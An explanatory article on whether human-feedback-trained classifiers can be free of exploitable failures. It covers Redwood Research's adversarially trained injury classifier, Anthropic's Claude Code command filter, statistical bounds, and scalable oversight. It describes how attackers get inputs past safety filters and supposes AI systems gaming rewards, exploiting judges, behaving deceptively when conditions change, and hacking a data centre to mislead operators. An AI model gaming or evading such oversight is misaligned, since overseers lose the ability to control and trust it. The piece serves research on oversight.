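# Can a classifier trained on human feedback have no exploitable failures, and what does that mean for scalable oversight?

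## What would it mean for a good/bad classifier to have no exploitable failures?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary email. AI developers use classifiers to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in other AI systems. One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is to have people label a large number of actions as good or bad, train a classifier to predict the labels, and use its predictions to steer a more capable system. This way, nobody has to write down a complete rule for good behaviour. But a classifier trained on a finite sample of labels will make some mistakes, and the more capable system may find them, by accident or because its training rewards it for doing so.

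### From human labels to a score

The simplest label is a yes or a no. In 2021 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research hired contractors to read short passages of fiction and label whether anyone got hurt. *Redwood Research's current project* describes how the team trained a language model on those labels to estimate the probability that someone gets hurt in a new passage. Someone then has to pick a cut-off to turn that probability into a yes or a no. A stricter cut-off lets through fewer passages in which someone gets hurt, but it also rejects more harmless ones.

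Many systems learn from comparisons instead. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a loop in which an AI agent acts in a game or simulation and a person picks the better of two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long. The choices train a "reward predictor", now usually called a reward model, and its scores train the agent. About 900 choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of the person's time, while the agent gained about 70 hours of experience. People reviewed only around 0.1% of what the agent did, and the reward model predicted their judgement of the rest.

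The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard recipe. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore predict that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. This means a reward model contains no natural line between good and bad, and somebody has to draw one. The scores are also "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), because many scoring functions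 fit the same comparisons equally well but give different scores to actions unlike any that people compared.

The labels also contain errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people judge under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. In the 2017 work, one simulated robot placed its hand between the camera and an object, and evaluators thought it had grasped the object. A classifier that matched their labels perfectly would have made the same mistake.

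### Filter, training signal, judge of plans

One way a trained classifier can guide another system is as a filter that checks each output and blocks the bad ones. Redwood's story generator wrote continuations until one passed its filter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail a comparable filter in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that checks commands before they run on a user's computer. That filter is a general language model following written criteria, whereas Redwood's was a model fitted to labels, but it does the same job and can fail in the same ways.

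A classifier used as a training signal changes the other system, because training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Redwood planned this as a second step, to get a single generator that no longer needed a filter. If the classifier instead judges plans, it scores many candidates and the system carries out the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error, so choosing the top plan out of a thousand favours plans that the classifier overrates, and choosing out of a million favours them more.

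These arrangements put different amounts of pressure on the classifier. If a generator's outputs aren't selected to pass the filter, they exploit its errors only by chance. Retrying after a refusal is already a limited search for those errors, which is one reason Anthropic's filter calls in a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A system in training may make millions of attempts and be updated after each one.

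### Rare errors and worst cases

Suppose a company uses a classifier to screen commands on its computers. Reviewers carefully check 100,000 ordinary commands and disagree with the classifier on ten. Its in-distribution error rate, meaning the error rate on inputs drawn in the same way as its training data, is 0.01%. In all ten errors, the command deletes a backup whose file name ends in a long string of digits, and the classifier passes every command of that sort. Each of these errors is a false negative, a bad action that the classifier accepts as good.

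In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the classifier's verdict on an action $x$, $h(x)$ the verdict of careful people, and $D$ the source from which actions come. The two quantities that matter are

$$\text{error rate} = \Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)\neq h(x)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_x \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq h(x)]$$

The worst case equals 1 if the classifier gives even one wrong verdict, however rare the input. The error rate depends on $D$. When employees type the commands, the classifier misjudges one in 10,000. Suppose an agent takes over the job, and its training rewards free disk space and penalises blocked commands. If it discovers the odd file names, it may delete almost nothing but files with those names. Most of the commands that get through would then be bad, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the test result is still correct for employees' commands.

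A high accuracy figure can mislead even without such a shift. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that accepts every command is right 99.99% of the time. Anthropic therefore reports both the share of dangerous actions its filter lets through (the false-negative rate) and the share of harmless actions it blocks (the false-positive rate). The filter let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

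An input used deliberately to make a model fail is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a modified sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. This suits research on images, where an attacker typically alters a photograph's pixels slightly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) puts no limit on the attacker's method and counts any clear image that the model confidently mislabels, including those found by rotating a picture or guessing. The wider definition fits a classifier of actions, because an AI system choosing what to do need not start from a harmless action and alter it. An exploitable failure is then a bad action that the classifier accepts and that a particular searcher, with particular resources, can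 find.

### Alexander's requirement

Scott Alexander stated the requirement in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay about Redwood's attempt to build a violence classifier that nobody could fool. He described what success would look like for a system on its way to superintelligence but still weak enough to train. People would test it in a million situations, label its behaviour good or bad, and train it towards the good and away from the bad. They would then produce stranger and stranger adversarial examples and train on those too, until "there is no obscure sub-sub-corner where we and the AI disagree".

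The corners matter because a category can go wrong in cases the labels don't cover. Alexander gives the example of an AI that learns to make money without committing crimes. If no labelled example involved a child, it might learn not to murder adults but learn nothing about murdering children. This could happen even if the AI had learned that children are human, because the labels would leave open whether the category includes murdering them.

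He concluded that the approach needs at least three things: a way to change what an AI believes about its situation, a way to get truthful explanations from it, and a classifier that sorts actions into good and bad "with zero (?) possible adversarial examples". The question mark leaves open whether the number has to be zero. Redwood had the same doubt a year earlier. *Redwood Research’s current project* sets the goal that the system never describe an injury, but Redwood was unsure how seriously to take "never" and suggested aiming for "some number of nines of reliability".

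Redwood's plan also allowed the classifier to reject plenty of safe text, as long as it never passed dangerous text and the remaining stories were about as good as before. The quality condition is essential because a classifier that rejects everything has no false negatives but is useless.

### Three readings of "zero"

On the strictest reading, the classifier makes no error on any possible input. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that came close to this standard. A model had to tell birds from bicycles and could abstain when unsure, but it lost if it gave one confident wrong answer to an image that every human judge found obvious. Attackers would have the model's full code and parameters, because the organisers wanted models that made no confident mistakes, not just models whose mistakes were hard to find. The model also had to answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary images, so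 that it could not win by always abstaining. But the main prize was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days, which would show only that nobody had found a mistake in that time.

Testing alone cannot show that a classifier has no exploitable failures. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-piece passages, far too many to test, so a strict guarantee would require a proof. It would also require a correct answer for every input, which human categories rarely provide. Brown and colleagues set ambiguous images aside. Astral Codex Ten reports that Redwood's definition of violence was eight pages long and had to specify that wounding a vampire counts but wounding a skeleton does not.

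In a weaker sense, a classifier has no exploitable failures if a given attacker can't find an error. This depends on the attacker as well as the classifier, so it can stop being true when the attacker improves. Suppose an attacker simply tries actions at random. If each try hits a failure with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one hit in $N$ independent tries is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion, a thousand tries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure, but ten billion tries will almost always find one. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores or internal workings needs far fewer tries, because they can use each near miss to choose what to try next.

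Research on image classifiers bears this out. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a model's true risk on worst-case inputs from the risk that a particular attack reveals. A defence can lower the second risk without lowering the first by making its errors harder for that attack to find. Using a different search method, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of several recently published defences to nearly zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. Text classifiers have the same gap between ordinary tests and deliberate attack. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood's final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary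 data, but contractors with a purpose-built tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure.

In comments on the project published in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute newsletter (MIRI, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether people would always be able to fool the classifier again after it had trained on the examples that fooled it before. Even if they could, the work would still have value. Vassilev and colleagues note that testing can block many attacks and make the rest require more effort or skill than likely attackers have. That is good protection against a casual attacker, but it is much harder to rely on when an AI system is searching for failures and growing more capable during training.

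On the most permissive reading, a classifier has no exploitable failures if its error rate is low enough for its use. Anthropic openly applies this standard to the classifier that blocks dangerous commands in Claude Code. Its engineers call a 17% false-negative rate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for users who examine each command carefully. Most users seem not to be that careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Based on that comparison, the company made the classifier the default for many customers, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

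The acceptable false-negative rate depends on how many commands agents issue and how much damage a missed one could do. If agents issue a million commands a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier with a 17% false-negative rate lets through 17 dangerous commands a day. A firm with good backups might accept that, but nobody would if one such command could do irreparable harm.

On the permissive reading, the failure rate must be low enough on the actions the system will actually take. Anthropic found a 7% miss rate, down from 12% before repairs, on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had built to get past the filter, and warned readers not to take this as the rate on real traffic. Similarly, a rate measured on real traffic describes a system that is not trying to get past the filter, so it no longer applies if training later rewards the system for passing. Whether the failure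 rate is "low enough" for a classifier used as a training signal therefore depends on how strong the searcher is.

### Why this matters for scalable oversight

All of this assumes that people can tell good actions from bad when they look closely. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that, during training, some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any example but is too expensive to run on every output, so the classifier substitutes for it. A careful reader can judge a sentence about an injury, but may not be able to judge a large program or a long scientific argument written by a system more capable than its reviewers.

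Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work in that situation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as giving accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. Some proposals have AI systems criticise or argue against each other. Others, such as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, break a hard judgement into pieces that people can handle (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). As of October 2026, no leading AI company had been documented using such protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

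A scheme of this kind can improve the labels, but it does not determine how a model trained on them will behave on actions that nobody labelled. Most of these schemes also leave the final decision to a judge, human or machine, who accepts or rejects what the stronger system offers. When training rewards the stronger system for acceptance, as it does for both sides in a debate, the judge can be exploited in the same way as the classifier. The system being supervised benefits from finding any mistake the judge makes reliably, and it is also the system most able to find one.

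## How close did a classifier trained on human labels come?

The most direct test is Redwood Research's injury classifier, which Redwood built and attacked in 2021 and 2022. The classifier had 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Surge AI, a company that supplied labellers, described the target as "99.999% reliability" at a time when 95% or 99% was normal.

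### The task

Redwood gave a language model, the generator, three sentences of fan fiction. The generator had to add a fourth in which no one was injured and no existing injury got worse. Ziegler and colleagues used injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and labellers went by the most natural reading of the text.

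Redwood deliberately chose a definition that no program can check. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, gave two reasons in an August 2022 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that safety research must eventually deal with tasks that nobody can formally specify, and that researchers who have an automatic check may be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult people.

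### Labels, attacks and retraining

The generator was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood trained further on fan fiction. The team mistakenly took the story files in alphabetical order and stopped early, so most of the text was about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler conceded to Filan that the ordinary test results might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

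Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so Redwood looked for passages likely to contain one, such as those with the word "sliced" and a weapon but no bread. Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets, each a prompt with its completion, as injurious, harmless or unsure. About 10% were injurious, and Redwood treated "unsure" as injurious in training. To make the baseline classifier, Redwood further trained (fine-tuned) DeBERTa, an existing language model, on these labels.

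Three rounds of attack followed. In the manual round, contractors typed their own stories into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they believed it contained an injury but the classifier's estimated probability of an injury was below 5%. This produced 1,492 stories. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and Redwood kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted.

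In the last round, contractors used a tool to edit snippets that already contained an injury until the classifier's score fell below 5%. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on any word, it listed replacements ranked by how far each would lower the score. Contractors produced 4,904 snippets this way. Scott Alexander tried the tool for Astral Codex Ten. One sentence that described a nuclear explosion as a flower of light scored 38%. With more edits, such as naming the bomber "the Chrysalis", he got the score down to 0.75%.

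Labellers checked every snippet from all three rounds, because an attacker may think a story injurious when other readers don't. They judged 46% of the manual snippets, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites to be injurious, or roughly 6,400 real failures among 18,910 new examples. Redwood added all the new examples to the training data with their labels, and trained a new classifier after each round. In the final comparison, Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary snippet for every new one, so every classifier trained on the same number of examples.

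Redwood let contractors write sentences that the generator, GPT-Neo, would almost never produce. A future AI system might deliberately try to get past its filter, so the team wanted to find every weakness, including those that GPT-Neo would not trigger by chance.

The team also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. The team had no automatic way to check whether an altered story still contained an injury, and a model that could do this would be a better classifier than the one under attack. Filan objected that an attacking model could still find useful cases for people to label, and Ziegler agreed that his team had overstated the point.

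### A strict cut-off

The final filter rejected any completion to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This cut-off was about 25 times stricter than the one contractors had to beat while the team was collecting training data. To set it, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to pick the better completion from pairs of unfiltered ones, then used these choices to estimate how often a filtered completion would beat an unfiltered one at each cut-off, counting a tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. They chose the strictest cut-off at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%.

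A direct comparison on 5,000 prompts confirmed the estimate, with scores between 49.2% and 49.6%. The main drawback was extra computing. In use, the filter rejected 50–60% of the generator's proposals, so the generator had to write two or more sentences, on average, for each one that passed. On 13 of the 5,000 prompts, the final classifier rejected all 100 attempts.

Stories are an easy case for a strict filter because a scene can continue in many equally good ways. Even so, the filter could leave only continuations that abandoned the story. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, the only continuation of a nuclear bombing scene that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect a strict filter to reduce quality more on tasks that allow less freedom.

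### Results on ordinary stories

For the main test, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2.4%. Ziegler and colleagues reported the following results:

| Training data | Injuries missed | Estimated failure rate after filtering (95% interval) | Harmless completions rejected |
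|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only (baseline) | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 25.5% |
| Plus manual attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites (final) | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 24.5% |

The failure rate measures how often the whole system, generator and filter together, still outputs an injury. It needs a correction because the generator keeps trying until a sentence passes. A fight scene may take 20 tries, and each try gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. The team therefore gave such prompts more weight:

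$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\hat p_i}$$

The sums run over the test snippets that the classifier accepted. $c_i$ is 1 if people found an injury in snippet $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p_i$ is the share of 100 fresh completions of the same prompt that the classifier accepted. If the classifier accepts only one completion in 20, the snippet counts 20 times.

Filtering with the baseline classifier cut the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, roughly 800-fold, before any adversarial training. The final classifier's rate was 0.002%, but the difference is too small to measure. Each classifier missed two snippets, including one that both missed, so the gap between the estimates comes mainly from the weights on the other two. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger than the intervals show, because one more miss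 on a heavily weighted prompt would have raised the estimate considerably.

The labels were also nearly too unreliable to measure further improvement. The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them, and the researchers thought only one clearly involved an injury. In another, a character remarks that Logan didn't look so good last time, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. The two labellers had disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, while the final classifier missed only two injuries. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the labellers couldn't answer "unsure".

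About 99.998% of the filtered completions were free of injuries, which is close to the 99.999% target, but 97.6% would have been free of them with no filter. The final classifier was much further from the target when measured by the share of injuries it caught. It missed injuries at a rate of about 82 in 100,000, while the target allows one in 100,000.

### Results under attack

Ziegler told Filan that the two kinds of test correspond loosely to two ways a deceptive AI system could fail. The system might misbehave at random, but too rarely for anyone to notice during training. Tests on ordinary inputs are meant to catch this kind of failure. Or it might behave well until it meets a situation that clearly differs from training, and deliberate attacks are meant to imitate such situations.

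For the attack test, Redwood assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without revealing which one. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find an adversarial example for the baseline classifier (95% interval 12 to 14) and 26 minutes for the final one (24 to 29). In a smaller experiment without the tool, the averages were 20 minutes (16 to 24) and 44 minutes (31 to 67). Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but at 26 minutes each, ten people working eight-hour days would still find about 185 failures a day.

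The final classifier caught most of the examples that contractors had made to fool earlier versions, and the examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions. This suggests that retraining removed some failures without creating many new ones, at least for this style of attack.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten adversarial examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst example from the baseline's sample, a character lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier's sample only implied that someone's father had died earlier.

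But that comparison reflects the contractors' habits as much as the classifier. Using the same tool, a researcher needed about an hour to find a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After the paper came out, another search found a similar passage with exploding eyes in around 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the cut-off of 0.18%. The passage opens with a couple enjoying flowers, the man dies in one short clause, and it ends with a list of patrol vehicles and watercraft. Astral Codex Ten printed several more like it, one of which scored only 0.03%. They have romance before the violence and often text from an unrelated genre after it.

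### Redwood's reassessment

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview with Filan. He was more critical in September 2022 in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under his username. He wrote that Redwood had fallen well short of its goal of a system that never described an injury. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and highly egregious failures remained. The post also apologised for the tone of Redwood's earlier announcement, which had given a misleading impression of how much the project had achieved.

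A follow-up analysis suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. The team scored tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, this time with an ordinary cut-off of 50%. The classifier marked more than 99% of them harmless, although labellers had found most of them injurious. The extra protection must therefore have come from modest rises in score that mattered only at the strict cut-off. dmz also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot signs of the contractors' editing. If so, the doubled attack time is weak evidence of how well the classifier would resist a different attacker.

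But Redwood did not think the project had demonstrated a negative result, because mistakes in its training process could explain the outcome. It took the results as evidence that robustness can't be achieved "easily" in a hard setting, and as weak evidence about what better work on a more tractable task might achieve.

### Why the failures remained

One possible reason is that Redwood retrained too rarely. It updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. dmz thought that retraining after each of many small batches would have stopped the old tricks from working and pushed contractors to find new ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

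The instructions to contractors may also have been wrong. Redwood told them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character says that something had looked easy the day before, and the scene implies that someone else had slit a throat. At the start of the tool-assisted round, labellers found a clear injury in only 40% of submissions and were unsure about another 30%. A classifier trained on such examples might well miss an exploding heart. But this doesn't explain why the classifier failed to learn the borderline cases.

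The model was small and trained on only a few thousand adversarial examples, which could account for that. Some failures also required more understanding than the classifier had. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the completion is "Unfortunately, the timer ran out." Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, but thought they would leave researchers in "qualitatively the same situation", because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people do. Weak understanding is a poor explanation for the exploding eyes, though, because that passage states outright that the man died. A classifier that caught 2,445 of 2,447 ordinary injuries presumably responds to such words in most settings, but here the surrounding text seems to have outweighed them.

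In a comment on the post by dmz, Quintin Pope reported trying the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the violence when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, since the team had built the passage to fool one particular classifier. He said the important question was how easily someone with the same tools could find a failure in the new model. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed without the step-by-step instruction, so the instruction had made the difference, and agreed that attacking the step-by-step version would be interesting.

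Pope's test shows that a larger model could share the small classifier's mistake, and that written reasoning could correct it. It doesn't show that failures had become harder to find, because it covered one passage and nobody searched for new ones. The result also depended on the wording of the instruction, which Pope had adjusted. The more common phrase "Let's think step by step" often led to confused reasoning and in one case to the wrong answer.

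A strict cut-off would also be harder to apply, since GPT-3's written answer is a yes or a no. Pope suggested asking many times and rejecting the text if enough answers were yes. Detecting a 0.2% chance of a yes this way would take around 500 readings of each sentence.

The task may have been a bad choice. Ziegler told Filan that he wished Redwood had defined a narrow set of true catastrophes and trained the classifier to reject a wider set around them, as a safety margin. Redwood's broad definition counted vague hints as failures, so a classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. dmz proposed studying catastrophes that only a capable system could cause, such as hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false information. A system that can do this presumably understands what it is doing, so it might be easier to train it not to.

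If any of these explanations is right, a better-run project could still succeed. The pessimistic alternative is that a determined search will keep finding new failures, as it did with most of the image defences that Carlini and colleagues reviewed. Redwood doubled the attack time once, which is consistent with either view. Ten more doublings would raise the time needed to find a failure from 26 minutes to about 440 hours, which might deter many attackers, but Redwood didn't show that it could achieve a second doubling.

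### No repetition with stronger models

A commenter on the post asked why the project was ending when the team had so many ideas for fixing it, and dmz replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch and that the team would learn faster from simpler settings. Redwood turned to tasks that a program can check. One idea, according to Astral Codex Ten, was to classify whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. Using a program to check answers makes experiments much faster, but it removes the human judgement that made the injury project a test of Alexander's requirement.

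As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the injury experiment with a stronger model. Developers have since attacked and repaired much larger safeguard classifiers, but for different tasks and under different rules. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of Redwood's failure was due to the small model.

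## What can a finite number of labels guarantee?

Redwood's results came from one small model and one set of labels. Some limits apply to every classifier, however large or well trained, because they depend only on how many inputs people have and haven't checked.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose reviewers check $n$ random verdicts and find no mistakes. If the classifier's true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is given by

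$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier makes no errors in $n$ tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about $3/n$. This is known as the rule of three. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the error rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a system that made a million independent tries would hit about 30 failures. Its chance of hitting at least one in $N$ tries, $1-(1-p)^N$, passes 50% after about 23,000 tries and reaches 95% after 100,000. Reviewers would need almost 60 million tests without a failure to show that a million tries had at most a 5% chance of hitting one. Even if Redwood's final classifier had caught all 2,447 injuries in its test, reviewers could only have concluded from the rule that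 it missed fewer than about one in 800.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests come from the same source as later inputs, that the labels are correct, and that the search does not use the classifier's scores.

### Why training doesn't bring the error rate to zero

Learning theory gives a similar bound for a classifier based only on its training labels. Suppose a training algorithm chooses from a fixed set $H$ of classifiers, called a hypothesis class, and one classifier in $H$ is always right. The algorithm receives $m$ random labelled examples and returns any classifier in $H$ that agrees with all of them.

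A member with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ agrees with all $m$ labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The class contains at most $|H|$ such members, so the chance that even one of them fits the labels is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ gives the standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

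$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

If the class has only one member and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is the rule of three again. With a million candidates and 100,000 labels, the bound is about 17 in 100,000, which is less than six times the bound for a single classifier with the same number of labels.

The bound is useless for a typical neural network. If each of the 304 million parameters in Redwood's classifier takes 16 bits, $\ln|H|$ is about 3.4 billion. With 166,210 labels, the bound on the classifier's error rate is then above 20,000, although no error rate can exceed 1. Networks do far better in practice than the bound suggests, so developers measure their error rates on separate test sets.

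More labels shrink the bound on the error rate, but no finite number makes it zero. If every possible input has probability at least $q$, an error rate below $q$ implies zero errors. This guarantee can be practical when there are a few thousand possible inputs, but not for text.

### A single bad input

Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs and either all of them are harmless or exactly one is bad, with no clue to which one. A tester who checks $k$ inputs and finds nothing bad still doesn't know whether one of the other $N-k$ is bad. If there is a bad input, the chance that checking $k$ inputs finds it is $k/N$. To be certain that there isn't one, the tester has to check all $N$.

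A classifier trained on those labels has the same problem, because the rules "accept everything" and "accept everything except one particular unlabelled input" both fit every label. The labels therefore provide no basis for choosing between them.

For texts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N$ is about $10^{470}$. A billion computers, each checking a billion texts a second since the Big Bang, would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$.

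A classifier that rejects everything people haven't individually approved is guaranteed to have no false negatives as long as the approvals are right, without any further assumption. This would suit a machine with 200 possible commands, but an AI agent restricted in this way could do almost nothing new. Any more useful guarantee of zero false negatives requires an assumption about structure, meaning some reason why the labels people have given determine the correct labels for inputs they haven't seen.

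Classifiers work because human categories have a lot of structure. For example, if deleting one customer's only backup is bad, so is deleting another's. It is plausible that similar inputs *usually* deserve the same verdict, which is enough for a low error rate. Guaranteeing zero errors requires that they *always* do, under a measure of similarity that somebody can write down. But one misplaced space can turn a command that deletes a folder into one that deletes a whole disk. Passwords are an even clearer exception, because a string that differs by one character won't open the account.

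We could also assume that the correct rule belongs to a small, known class. This is reasonable for balanced parentheses, but much less so for injuries.

### Two results on human feedback

Two recent papers examine how many labels a system needs when it learns from human feedback. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers people whose comparisons are biased in a small, unmarked share $\alpha$ of situations. The learner has to work out which of two worlds it is in. The worlds differ only in which action is better in those situations. In one world, each label favours the better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and in the other with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is the value lost by following the wrong world's policy, Gaikwad shows that after $n$ queries the worst-case expected loss is at least

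$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2$$

This bound shrinks quickly as the number of queries grows, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, then after 50,000 queries the bound is about a hundred-thousandth of $\gamma$. The number of queries needed grows like $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, so rare situations require many queries, but not a prohibitive number. Gaikwad also argues that a flag marking the biased situations would let a learner reach any chosen loss $\eta$ with about $\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\ln(\gamma/\eta)$ queries.

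The paper's definitions lead to a much worse result when there are only two actions, A and B. Suppose A is better in one world and B is better in another, but labels favour A 55% of the time in both. The learner then can't tell which world it is in, however many labels it gets. If the stakes are equal in the two worlds, every policy loses at least $\gamma/2$ in one of them.

The lower bound still holds in this case but is far too weak, and the claim about the flag is false. A flag would show where people are biased, but not whether to accept their labels or reverse them. The published formulas apply to a different case, in which labels lean towards whichever of A and B is better. People are then right slightly more than half the time, so their errors are noise that more labels can average out.

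*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a more positive result for a different task. A model writes $k$ answers to a prompt, and the learner must pick a good one. The learner trains on $m$ prompts, each with $k$ answers that are all correctly labeled good or bad. The model must have at least a fixed chance $\gamma$ of writing a good answer to any prompt (a different $\gamma$ from Gaikwad's), so enough attempts will almost certainly include a good one.

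The learner first learns to pick the good answer from pairs with one good and one bad answer. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidate answers and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose $B$ of the candidates are bad, at least one is good, and the learner judges every good-bad pair correctly. Each good answer beats all the bad ones, so it has at least $B$ wins. A bad answer can beat only other bad answers, so it has at most $B-1$ wins, and the returned answer must be good.

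Whether a finite number of labels is enough depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension of the class of possible reward rules. Take a list of prompts, each with a pair of answers, and choose one winner from each pair. If, for every possible choice of winners, some rule in the class calls all the winners good and all the losers bad, then labels on some pairs give no information about the others. The alignment dimension $d$ is the length of the longest list with this property. If there is no longest list, no finite number of labels is enough, for much the same reason as with the single bad input. If $d$ is finite, the number of training prompts that suffices for a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, is roughly

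$$m \approx \frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}\left(d+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right), \qquad k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula for $m$ leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors. If the model writes a good answer 10% of the time, reducing the failure rate to 1% requires 53 candidates per prompt. Reducing it to 0.1% requires 77 candidates and about 20 times as many labelled prompts. The proofs of the upper and lower bounds are correct, but the upper bound never reaches zero.

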